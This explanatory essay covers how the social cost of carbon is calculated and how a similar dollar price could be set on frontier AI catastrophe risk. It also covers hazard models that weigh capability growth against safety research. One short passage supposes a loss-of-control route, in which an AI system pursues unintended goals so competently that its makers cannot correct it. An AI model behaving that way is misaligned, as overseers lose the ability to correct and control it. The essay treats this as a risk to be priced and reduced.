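# Social cost of carbon methods and the pricing of frontier AI catastrophe risk

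## The carbon figure and the idea of an AI equivalent

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US government agencies used official versions of it for more than a decade to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Some economists now want to put a monetary value on the risk that developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ends in catastrophe, and the carbon figure is the obvious precedent. The idea behind the carbon figure is about a century old and isn't specific to climate.

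### Smoke, neighbours and taxes

A factory that burns coal pays for its coal, workers and machines, but not for the soot on the neighbours' washing or for their doctors' bills. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. As Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*, an introductory article from the International Monetary Fund, the owner looks only at the factory's own costs, which are lower than the cost to society, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to count everyone's losses.

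Suppose the owner could run one more shift a week, which would bring in $50 of profit but do $70 of harm next door through its smoke. That $70 is the marginal external cost, the extra harm to others from one more unit of an activity. If the owner runs the shift, the owner and neighbours together end up $20 worse off. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou suggested that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. A Pigouvian tax is a tax per unit set equal to the marginal external cost. With a tax of $70 a shift, the owner drops the extra shift. If the shift brought in $90 of profit before the tax, the owner would run it and pay the tax, which is also the right result because the gain exceeds the harm.

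The argument reverses when an activity benefits outsiders. Helbling's standard example is research, which helps people who never paid for it. Firms therefore do too little of it, which gives governments a reason to subsidise it. AI development is a form of research, and it both helps and harms outsiders. A price on catastrophe risk would cover only some of these effects.

Ronald Coase thought the tax was often a mistake. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) pointed out that stopping the smoke hurts the factory, and that the neighbours may be able to avoid the damage more cheaply than the owner can. If the two sides can bargain at no cost, they will reach the most valuable arrangement whichever side has the legal right. Coase knew that bargaining is never free, and for smoke that affects a vast number of people he named direct regulation as an alternative. Climate change is an extreme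 case. Everyone shares the atmosphere and nobody owns it, so a polluter has no one to bargain with. The same is true of a technology that might kill people all over the world. Private bargaining can't work in either case, which leaves taxes, rules or some mixture.

### What the carbon figure is for

The social cost of carbon is the present dollar value of all future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. It is a marginal external cost like the $70 above, except that the harm spreads over the whole planet and lasts for centuries. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the figure should in principle include changes in farm output, health, flood damage, energy systems, conflict, migration and the services that ecosystems provide, counting gains as well as losses. The report's central estimate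 is $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, calculated with models that link the economy, emissions, the climate and economic damage.

Analysts mostly use the figure for multiplication. If a regulation would have kept a million tonnes out of the air in 2020, they credit it with a climate benefit of $190 million and set that against what the regulation costs companies and consumers. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, names EPA and the Department of Energy as the main users, and adds that agencies have also applied the estimates to oil and gas leasing. (A presidential order of January 2025 withdrew the official estimates.)

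The figure can also guide a carbon tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, gives Pigou's usual rule for a corrective tax, that the rate should approximate the marginal external cost. Under a tax of $190 a tonne, a power company that can avoid emitting a tonne for less than $190 will do so, and one that cannot will pay the tax. The government does not need to know which companies can avoid emissions for less than the tax. This is much of the appeal of a price, and a reason to want one for AI, where developers know far more about their own options than any regulator does.

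### Putting deaths and distant harm into dollars

Most of the harm in an AI catastrophe would be deaths, so an AI figure needs a way to value deaths in money. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

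EPA's question-and-answer page *Mortality Risk Valuation* says the value of a statistical life is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The evidence comes from ordinary trade-offs between money and safety, such as buying smoke detectors or safer cars. Official values rise over time with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, but $10 million remains a convenient round number.

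In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to AI. He multiplies a 1 percent risk of death for everyone by $10 million, which gives $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000). EPA says its regulations typically cut risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1 percent risk over a decade is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, so the difference in size is smaller than it looks. The difference in kind is a more serious problem. People who buy smoke detectors are paying to reduce their own risk of death in a world that would carry on without them, so their purchases reveal little about what they would pay to keep everyone from dying at once.

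That difference in kind is the more serious problem, and no choice of dollar value removes it.

Analysts also have to convert future costs and benefits into today's money, which they do by reducing them at a yearly rate called the discount rate. At 2 percent a year, $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now counts as about $138 today, and at 5 percent it counts as less than $8. Because a tonne of carbon dioxide does harm for so long, the choice of rate can change the carbon figure a great deal. For AI, the effect depends on whose losses are counted. At 2 percent, discounting reduces the losses from a catastrophe ten years away by less than a fifth, so the rate makes little difference if only people now alive are counted. It makes a very large difference if the count includes later generations who would never be born.

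### Frontier AI and who bears the loss

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers will soon change. Catastrophe here means an AI-caused event that kills a large number of people, with human extinction as the extreme case.

One route to such an event is an engineered pandemic. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, explains that in nature a disease that kills its hosts too quickly spreads less, but a human designer need not respect that limit. Language models reduce the knowledge an attacker needs, and AI tools for biological design reduce the engineering skill. Another route is an attack on infrastructure such as power or water systems. Faivre and Cen note that recent frontier models have lowered the effort, cost and skill that cyberattacks take, though it is less clear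 that such an attack could kill as many people as a pandemic. A third route is loss of control, in which an AI system, not necessarily a malicious one, pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and does so competently enough that they cannot correct it in time.

A developer, its owners and its staff would suffer in any of these events, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss. At $10 million a life, a pandemic that killed ten million people would be a loss of $100 trillion, and no company could pay compensation on that scale. Insurance might have put a price of sorts on the risk through a yearly premium, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. The Australian Treasury lecture observes that future generations cannot vote, sue, buy insurance or bargain.

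Competition makes this worse. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a worse result for all. Each company reasons that the others will carry on even if it slows down, and that it may be more careful than they are, so it races. Faivre and Cen conclude that firms do not account for the costs of catastrophic risk when they decide on scaling and release. That is a little strong, since a company has some reason to avoid its own ruin, but it is hard to dispute that firms give these costs too little weight.

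Unlike the factory's smoke, which does harm every working day, an AI catastrophe may never happen. The risk is still an external cost. People pay to reduce their chance of dying, so a company that raises that chance takes something of value from them even in a year when no catastrophe occurs.

### Total loss, marginal cost and the value of prevention

Three quantities can be taken for "the cost of AI risk". They can be distinguished using the numbers in Coase's best-known example, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton.

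| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss per year | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

With three steers, the total loss is $6 a year. The marginal cost of the third steer is $3, which the rancher should have to weigh when deciding whether to add it. A charge of $2, the average loss per steer, would be too low.

The value of prevention is yet another quantity. In Coase's example, a fence costs $9 a year. It would save $6 of crops with three steers and $10 with four, so it is worth building for four steers but not for three. A poor fence that stopped half the damage from four steers would be worth at most $5. Once a good fence is in place, another steer does no damage, so the marginal cost falls to zero unless the bigger herd needs a stronger fence.

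For AI, the total expected loss is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. Jones's $100,000 per person is an estimate of this total. If one more large training run, the computation that produces a new model, raised the probability of extinction from 1 percent to 1.001 percent, the marginal external cost of that run would be $100 per person. The marginal cost cannot be calculated from the total expected loss alone. At a 1 percent risk, it could be high if every new run adds to the danger, or zero if the danger comes entirely from models that already exist. Calculating it requires the hazard curve, which relates the amount or kind of AI development to the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

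What society should spend on prevention depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline case, spending can remove at most half the risk, so by the simple arithmetic above it would be worth at most $50,000 per person. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, and Gilson reports that in about a third of them the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money did too little to reduce it. The best prevention budget can therefore be zero even when the expected loss is huge. A prevention budget also does not determine a tax rate. A government could have good reason to spend heavily on safety research and still not know what to charge for a training run.

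The carbon figure is strictly a marginal cost, but not everyone who wants an AI equivalent wants a marginal cost. Some people think economists should build the AI figure as they built the carbon figure, with a hazard curve in place of the climate model. Others think economists should value the whole risk and ask how much it is worth spending to reduce it. A third group would first choose a limit on the risk and then derive the price that meets it at least cost, a calculation that EPA keeps separate from valuing damages. A fourth group thinks governments should control the testing and release of dangerous models directly rather than rely on a tax.

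## How models turn a tonne of carbon into dollars

Nobody can directly observe the harm from one tonne of carbon dioxide, so economists use integrated assessment models to simulate the future with and without some extra carbon dioxide, then put a dollar value on the difference. Pricing AI catastrophe risk the same way would require a counterpart for each step of this calculation.

### Two runs and a subtraction

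Modelers first project population, income and emissions, which EPA's 2023 report does to the year 2300. A climate model converts the emissions into a temperature for each year. A damage function, an equation that turns a physical change such as warming into a monetary loss, then gives each year's damage. These steps make up the baseline run.

Next the analysts pick a year, add a small pulse of emissions to it, and run everything again. Each later year comes out very slightly warmer, with slightly more damage. They subtract the baseline damage from the new damage year by year, discount the differences back to the year of the pulse, add them up, and divide by the number of tonnes in the pulse. The result is the social cost of carbon for that year. (The pulse is usually much bigger than a tonne, because one tonne warms the planet by too little to show up reliably in the arithmetic.)

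Suppose the future consists of three thirty-year periods, and the pulse is a billion tonnes emitted at the start. All the numbers below are invented. To keep the discounting simple, we assume each period's damage falls in its first year.

| Period | Damage without the pulse | Damage with the pulse | Difference | Difference in today's money at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 29 | $10,000 billion | $10,010 billion | $10 billion | $10.0 billion |
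| Years 30 to 59 | $40,000 billion | $40,030 billion | $30 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Years 60 to 89 | $90,000 billion | $90,060 billion | $60 billion | $18.3 billion |

The last column adds up to about $45 billion. Dividing that by a billion tonnes gives $45 a tonne. Without discounting, it would be $100 a tonne.

The $45 result depends on the difference in damage between the two runs, not on the $140 trillion total. If the damage function overstated the loss by $5 trillion in every period of both runs, the error would cancel out. Economists can therefore be quite wrong about the total cost of climate change and still get the carbon figure right, as long as they know how steeply damage rises with warming.

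The differences persist because carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning that it accumulates and its harm depends on the total present, not only on each year's emissions. In a calculation EPA cites for a tonne emitted in 2022, the discounted yearly harm rises quickly until 2050, peaks around 2070 and then declines slowly until 2300.

### DICE, FUND and PAGE

Before 2023, the US government's figures came from three models that economists had built in the early 1990s. William Nordhaus first presented DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy) in 1990. Chris Hope developed PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) a year later for European decision-makers. Richard Tol's FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation, and Distribution) began as a tool for studying international transfers of capital in climate policy. From 2010, according to EPA, officials ran all three with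 the same key inputs but kept each developer's own damage function. The official figure was therefore in effect an average of three research groups' judgements about how much warming costs.

DICE has the simplest damage function. In its basic form, the share of world output lost in a year is

loss = a × T²

where T is warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times and a is a coefficient fitted to published damage estimates. Take a to be 0.25 percent of output, a round number for illustration. The loss is then 1 percent of output at 2 degrees (0.25 × 4) and 4 percent at 4 degrees (0.25 × 16). Doubling the warming quadruples the loss, whatever the coefficient.

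The social cost of carbon depends on the slope of the damage curve. An extra hundredth of a degree costs about 0.01 percent of output if the world is already 2 degrees warmer, and about 0.02 percent if it is 4 degrees warmer. So the harm from a tonne emitted today depends on other emissions, past and future.

The evidence behind the coefficient was thin for a long time. The 2013 version of DICE drew on a survey of 14 studies, and the 2016 version drew on a survey of 26. Nordhaus then added 25 percent for damages the studies had missed, a guess that is arguably better than assuming those damages were zero.

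FUND is more detailed, with separate equations for effects such as farming, space heating and sea-level rise. PAGE divides each region's damage into economic losses, sea-level rise, losses outside markets, and what Hope called discontinuities, such as extreme melting of the Greenland ice sheet. In the 2009 version, a discontinuity becomes possible once warming passes a threshold between 2 and 4 degrees. Only one can happen, and its effects build up over time and are permanent. Hope multiplied the loss from a discontinuity by its probability and added the result to the other damages. If an event had a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost 20 percent of output, it would add 2 percent of output to the damages. This calculation is the part of the three early models closest to what pricing AI catastrophe risk would require.

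### EPA's four modules

In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended splitting the calculation into four modules so that specialists could improve each one separately. *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), a public comment on EPA's draft by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, quotes the recommendations. The module for population, income and emissions should combine statistics with expert judgement. The climate module should be a simple Earth system model that passes defined tests. The damage module should be transparent and use recent research, and the discounting module should account for economic growth. The institute praised EPA for following all these recommendations, but it isn't a neutral judge, because it had led the work on the projections and one of the damage models that EPA adopted.

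Expert judgement shapes the early steps of the calculation. To project population, the researchers extended the United Nations' statistical method to 2300 and asked ten demographers to review the result. The reviewers thought the range for world fertility in 2300 was too narrow and wanted its lower end to be 1.2 children per woman instead of the model's 1.66, so the researchers widened it. The emissions projections also draw on experts' views, including on future climate policy. A price for AI catastrophe risk that relied on expert opinion would therefore have a precedent, although demographers at least have long records of births and deaths on which to base their judgements.

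The climate module, FaIR (Finite Amplitude Impulse Response), converts emissions into atmospheric concentrations, and concentrations into global temperature. Its developers calibrated it to much larger climate models, but it is small enough for EPA to run thousands of times. Separate models estimate sea-level rise.

The discounting module uses a central rate that starts near 2 percent and varies with economic growth.

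For damages EPA used three separate functions and gave them equal weight.

The Climate Impact Lab, a consortium of universities and a consulting firm, built the Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model (**DSCIM**). It divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions and covers energy use, labour, farming, coasts, and deaths from heat and cold. For deaths, the researchers collected records from 40 countries with 38 percent of the world's population. They compared hotter and cooler years in the same place, which removes most of the other differences between places. To estimate how people adapt as they get richer and the climate warms, they compared the effect of heat in rich and poor places and in hot and cool ones. They inferred the cost of adaptation by assuming that people spend on protection until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety.

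The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE) models 184 countries and covers deaths, energy, farming and coasts. It relies more on pooling other researchers' findings. Its farming component starts with 1,010 estimates of how temperature affects crop yields, from 55 studies, and feeds them into a model of world trade, so that a bad harvest in one country can lead to more imports from another.

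**Howard and Sterner's meta-analysis.** A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. Howard and Sterner found 35 suitable studies of total climate damage, dropped 15 that duplicated others, and fitted a curve to the remaining 20. As in DICE, damage on this curve rises with the square of warming. EPA chose the version of the curve, out of several, that gives the lowest social cost of carbon.

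EPA presents DSCIM partly as an answer to critics such as the economist Robert Pindyck, who objected to the older damage functions. That seems fair for heat deaths, for which the researchers had decades of records, but it is less convincing for coasts, where the sea has not yet risen enough to show what a large rise would do. For coastal damage, both DSCIM and GIVE rely on an engineering-style model that selects the cheapest response for each stretch of coast, assuming that planners know exactly how far the sea will rise.

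### Three totals that agree and parts that don't

For a tonne emitted in 2020, at the central discount rate, EPA obtains $190 from DSCIM, $190 from GIVE and $200 from the meta-analysis. *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2023) calculates from EPA's draft that the highest of the three 2020 values exceeds the lowest by only 9 to 19 percent, depending on the discount rate. By comparison, counting damage worldwide instead of only in the United States multiplied an earlier official figure by about seven. The gap between models widens for later emissions, with DSCIM giving $450 and GIVE $360 for a tonne emitted in 2080.

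The agreement is less reassuring once the totals are broken down. These are EPA's values for a tonne emitted in 2030, in 2020 dollars:

| Type of damage | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and other health effects | $179 | $104 |
| Energy | –$4 | $10 |
| Labour | $47 | not covered |
| Farming | $4 | $103 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total as published | $233 | $219 |

(The DSCIM entries add up to $229, slightly less than the published total. The meta-analysis, which can't be split up in this way, gives $238.)

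Health makes up about 77 percent of the DSCIM total and 47 percent of the GIVE total. The two models' farming estimates differ by a factor of about 25. Adding the higher entry from each row would give $342 a tonne, and adding the lower entries, with no labour losses, would give $106. The near match between $233 and $219 is therefore partly luck. Part of the farming gap presumably arises because the models treat adaptation differently. The DSCIM researchers cut their estimated crop losses by more than half to allow for trade and for farmers switching crops.

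Because health is the largest item in both models, the figure also depends on how EPA values a death. The agency uses about $10 million for the United States in 2020 and adjusts the value elsewhere in proportion to income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for about $1 million. The same number of heat deaths therefore adds much less to the carbon figure in Niger than in Texas. Fraas and colleagues defend this adjustment by arguing that poorer countries have other priorities for their money.

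### Ten thousand futures, and what they omit

The result depends on uncertain quantities such as the population in 2200 and the sensitivity of the climate, so EPA uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different random draws for those quantities. EPA ran the pulse calculation 10,000 times for each combination of three damage functions and three discount rates. The published figure for each discount rate is the average of all runs across the three damage functions.

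Averaging over runs gives a different answer from running the model once with average inputs. Suppose warming is equally likely to reach 2 or 4 degrees. With the DICE-style function above, the average loss is 2.5 percent of output (halfway between 1 and 4), while the loss at the average warming of 3 degrees is 2.25 percent. Damage grows faster than warming, so the bad outcome raises the average loss by more than the mild one lowers it. EPA's results have a long tail of very harmful runs for a similar reason.

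The simulation includes only the uncertainties the modellers have quantified. GIVE varies the damage estimates for health and farming, but not those for energy and coasts. Any harm left out of the model counts as zero in all 10,000 runs.

The 2023 figure leaves out many harms, including most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification, the loss of species, conflict and migration. Its health component covers deaths from heat, cold and rising seas, but not infectious disease, malnutrition or wildfire smoke. The figure also omits many tipping points, thresholds beyond which a small change causes a large, often irreversible one. EPA cites one study in which adding eight tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon by about a quarter.

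EPA says the omissions likely make the figure too low. One of its peer reviewers, Fisher-Vanden, wrote that they could move the estimate in either direction. I think EPA's position is stronger, because DSCIM and GIVE already include the best-known benefits of carbon dioxide (faster crop growth and fewer deaths from cold), and most of the omitted effects are harmful.

EPA left out Howard and Sterner's estimate of an additional effect for catastrophic damages because it rested on five older studies that, in the agency's view, were not backed by data or explicit modelling of the catastrophes. The decision is defensible for a government agency that may have to justify its numbers in court, but it sets the additional effect at zero, which few if any people believe is right. Another reviewer, Kling, objected more generally to choices that lean low, arguing that an agency weighing costs against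 benefits should aim for the average. EPA replied that it had chosen lower estimates only where it lacked the evidence for an alternative. If officials applied the same standard to AI catastrophe risk, they might exclude all the damages they were trying to price.

### Does a hot year slow growth for good?

Economists can also estimate how temperature affects a country's entire output, without separating damages into categories. The National Academies advised against using this approach for the social cost of carbon because it doesn't show how warming causes harm and it misses losses outside markets, such as early deaths. It is still a useful check on the other models, and it has produced some of the largest damage estimates.

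Most of the disagreement is about how long the effect of heat lasts. If permanent warming lowers a country's output once, by 0.1 percent, output is still 0.1 percent lower seventy-five years later. If the same warming instead takes 0.1 percentage points off the growth rate every year, output is about 7 percent lower after seventy-five years, and the gap keeps widening. The two cases look almost the same in the first year of data, so small statistical choices can lead to very different forecasts.

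A comparison by economists mostly at EPA, writing in their own names, shows how much depends on this. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, ran eight published damage estimates through the same projections of population, income, emissions and temperature, keeping each study's own statistical results. In a separate check, they re-estimated the studies on one common dataset, and the results held up. The values below cover damage to the United States alone, so they aren't comparable with EPA's global figure of $230 for the same year.

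For a tonne emitted in 2030, seven of the studies imply a value between $10 and $65. The eighth, by Burke and colleagues in 2015, implies $1,000 and treats the effect on growth as permanent. In a 2025 study that gives a value of $38, Harding and colleagues assume that about 85 percent of the effect carries over from each year to the next, which leaves roughly a fifth after ten years. This difference in persistence accounts for much of the gap between $38 and $1,000.

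Recent research mostly favours effects that last for years but eventually fade. Nath and colleagues, whose 2025 estimate is the $65 at the top of the range, attribute the fading to technology spreading between countries, which keeps their growth rates from drifting apart forever. This research makes the $1,000 figure hard to defend as a central estimate, but it doesn't settle which of the other estimates is right.

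Kopits and colleagues describe their range as narrower than the published one. Without Burke, the studies' own computer code gives losses of 1.6 to 13.8 percent of US output in 2100, and using common inputs reduces this to 0.4 to 3.4 percent. The range is much narrower in percentage points, but the highest estimate is still more than eight times the lowest. Some of the fall in estimated losses comes from replacing a high-emissions scenario with projections that allow for future climate policy.

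The comparison also suggests that the sector-by-sector models miss a good deal of ordinary economic damage, in addition to the harms they are known to omit. Market losses account for only about $2 of the US value for 2030 in GIVE and about $4 in DSCIM, while the lowest whole-economy estimate is $10. When Kopits and colleagues added deaths from temperature and wildfire smoke to the whole-economy estimates, the range rose to between $46 and $99.

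### The Nature estimate and Uzbekistan

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated in *Nature* that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. They projected a 62 percent loss of world output in 2100, about three times the size of similar earlier estimates. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, based updated scenarios on the paper.

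Two critiques appeared in August 2025. The first found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. According to Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*, leaving out that country reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62 to 23 percent.

In the second critique, published in *Matters Arising*, Schötz (2025) argued that Kotz and colleagues had understated their uncertainty by neglecting correlations between regions. Neighbouring regions tend to have the same hot summers and recessions, so a hundred regions provide much less information than a hundred independent experiments would. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Schötz considered the results statistically insignificant after a proper correction.

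The three researchers accepted most of the criticism and revised their data and method. Their estimate of the income loss after 26 years fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the range of uncertainty widened. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the team retracted the paper in December 2025, planning to submit a new version for peer review, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

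EPA's 2023 figure came out before the paper and didn't use it, so the episode doesn't undermine that figure. But the episode shows how fragile a damage estimate can be even when researchers have decades of measurements from all over the world. Having those data also let other researchers find the fault by removing a country and rerunning the analysis.

### Why a price per tonne is possible

The disputes above are mostly about the size of the damage. Other parts of the calculation are better established, largely because of the properties of carbon dioxide.

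People can measure carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes. The gas stays in the atmosphere long enough to mix thoroughly, so a tonne from a power station in Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from a cement works in Vietnam. A regulator therefore doesn't need to know who emitted a tonne or why.

The models use physics to get from emissions to temperature. Climate scientists disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, but they agree on the mechanism and can check their models against measurements. Economists' work begins with estimating the losses that warming causes.

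Researchers can use past weather to estimate climate damages. Temperatures vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to the economy, which provides something like an experiment in every country, every year. Researchers can therefore estimate how heat affects death rates without waiting for the world to warm by 3 degrees. The estimates become less reliable for conditions further from those already observed. For example, Kopits and colleagues point out that the historical record contains no large-scale rise in sea level, so estimates based on past economic output can't include its cost.

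Analysts can also add up the effects of small changes in emissions, so they can multiply the cost per tonne by the number of tonnes a rule prevents. This can work even when there are tipping points. A single tonne will almost certainly not trigger one, but if nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, each tonne slightly raises the chance of crossing it, and modellers can include that increase in the average.

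Adding up marginal damages is accurate only for small changes. In the DICE-style example, damage at 2 degrees of warming rises by 1 percent of output per extra degree. At that rate, warming from 2 to 4 degrees would add a loss of 2 percent, but the damage function gives 3 percent.

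## The case for building an AI figure the same way

AI lacks most of what makes a price per tonne of carbon possible. Economists can't use physics to link a training run to a catastrophe, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from. The argument for an AI figure starts with what happens when officials don't have one.

If a rule required developers to spend $200 million a year on safety tests, that cost would enter the cost-benefit analysis in dollars. The rule's main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would add nothing to the total unless someone had put a dollar value on it. Officials could describe the benefit in words, but they would still have to weigh that description against a dollar figure. In Gilson's article, Jones grants that nobody quite knows the size of the risk but insists that it isn't zero. If Jones is right, analysts who leave the benefit out of the total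 are in effect using zero, the one value they can be sure is wrong.

Officials had a similar problem with bird flu. In 2012 researchers produced strains of H5N1 influenza that could spread through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for such work and commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks against the benefits. Gryphon put numbers on the risk of an accident but described the benefits only in words. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) calls this an "apples-to-oranges" comparison. AI regulation has the opposite gap, because companies can calculate what a rule costs them but nobody has quantified the danger.

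### An unpriced cost

No one appears to have published a dollar estimate of the harm, including catastrophe, from one more unit of AI development. Someone asked on an online forum whether anyone was doing for these risks what economists had done for carbon (*Is there any research on internalizing x-risks or global catastrophic risks*), and got no replies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the number of computing operations each company uses as a possible base for a Pigouvian tax, but the aim is to penalise inefficiency. The case for an AI figure therefore has to be assembled from arguments for parts of it.

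The case rests on Faivre and Cen's premise that catastrophic risk is an external cost of frontier AI. They count the fear it causes, and how people respond to that fear, as costs even if no catastrophe happens. Developers can increase these costs by boasting about a model's power, which is good marketing. For harms that can't be undone, Faivre and Cen want the charge close to the source, because a tax on customers' use of a model does little about the danger of having released it.

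They don't give a dollar value, though, and they call estimates of the probability and the expected harm inherently speculative. They accept that a uniform corrective tax on a rough proxy may be the second-best choice when nobody knows the exact cost. For the risks of large models, they suggest taxing profits above an ordinary level, but concede that this doesn't price harm at the margin. A company that lost money on a very dangerous model would owe nothing. A marginal figure is meant to supply the missing price.

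Two models suggest that, without a price on the risk, developers' fear of their own ruin would not make them cautious enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to deploy a technology that could ruin both. Even a developer that counts its own ruin in full deploys too early, because it leaves out the equal loss to its rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market is large enough, firms in their model race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

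In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar gives the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to eight billion people is $80 billion. The company's owners and staff bear almost none of that loss, so they have an incentive to go ahead even though the expected harm to everyone else exceeds the expected profit.

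Insurance won't supply the missing price either. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and larger ones are nearly uninsurable. Officials would therefore have to estimate the price themselves.

### The precedent in pathogen research

Farquhar and colleagues propose something close to this for dangerous biology. Risk assessors would estimate the chance that a type of experiment causes a pandemic, convert the expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, and add the result to the cost of the grant. Funders would then compare the project's scientific merit with its full cost to society. Compulsory liability insurance or a state-commissioned assessment could set the price. A state assessment would work even when nobody could later prove who was to blame, as when a terrorist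 uses a published result. The same difficulty would arise if someone used an AI model to design a pathogen.

Farquhar and colleagues argue for putting a number on even such an uncertain risk, because a funder who approves a risky experiment without an estimate has still implicitly judged the risk acceptable. An explicit estimate lets other people see and dispute that judgement, and it guards against the mistakes people make with small probabilities. They also point out that insurers already price terrorism and cyberattacks, which are hard to predict for similar reasons.

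The scheme doesn't require anyone to forecast the benefits of research, which is the hardest part of the problem. Reviewers still judge merit as they always have, but with a more accurate cost. An AI charge would work similarly, because each developer would weigh it against expected revenue, and officials wouldn't have to predict what a model will be worth. This advantage is smaller for AI than it sounds, because developers' revenue leaves out benefits to people who never pay them. A charge for the danger alone could therefore stop some runs that are worth having.

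### Four modules for AI

An AI version of the four carbon modules might look like this:

| Carbon module | AI counterpart | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Population, income and emissions | Scenarios of compute, capability and safeguards | The amount and kind of AI development each year |
| Climate | Hazard | The yearly probability of a catastrophe |
| Damages | Deaths and lost output | The loss in dollars if the catastrophe happens |
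| Discounting | Discounting | The value of that loss in today's money |

Analysts would compare simulation runs with and without an extra unit of AI development, as they do for carbon. The scenarios have to include safeguards as well as computing power, because the same AI model is less dangerous in a world that is ready for it.

Andrew Leigh, who gave the Australian Treasury lecture, builds this idea into a simple model of the hazard. The probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. For AI, A includes more powerful models, greater autonomy, better cyberattack skills and faster AI-assisted research. D includes alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), testing, monitoring, and institutions willing to slow a release when warning signs appear. A safety policy can therefore reduce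 the risk by slowing the growth of A, building up D, or both.

The price of an extra unit of AI development should therefore change over time, falling if defences improve faster than capabilities. Leigh expects markets to favour capabilities instead, because companies profit from improving them, while much of the benefit of better defences goes to their rivals and to later generations.

Leigh doesn't say how steeply the probability rises or falls. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does, in a model of a single AI laboratory. At any moment,

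hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger from having models of a given capability in use, since each month brings new chances for something to go wrong. The term k is the danger from each step up in capability, because training a stronger model is itself risky. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard from then on.

In Gan's main scenario, the laboratory puts 50 percent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The risk of people losing control of AI over 18 months is 75 percent. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up the growth of safety knowledge by only about a fifth, because part of the learning happens without dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. In one test, the laboratory moves a larger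 amount of computing power from customers to safety research and concentrates the effort early in the period, which lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent.

This is a working hazard module because an analyst can change an input and calculate the change in probability. Unlike a simple curve, it also accounts for two opposing effects of slowing capability research, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to each generation of dangerous models. In the case Gan examines most closely, the extra time for learning matters more, so slower research lowers the hazard.

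The model's inputs are weak. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says such numbers are judgements, not estimates. The model also measures lost services to customers and puts no dollar value on the catastrophe, so it would need a damage module.

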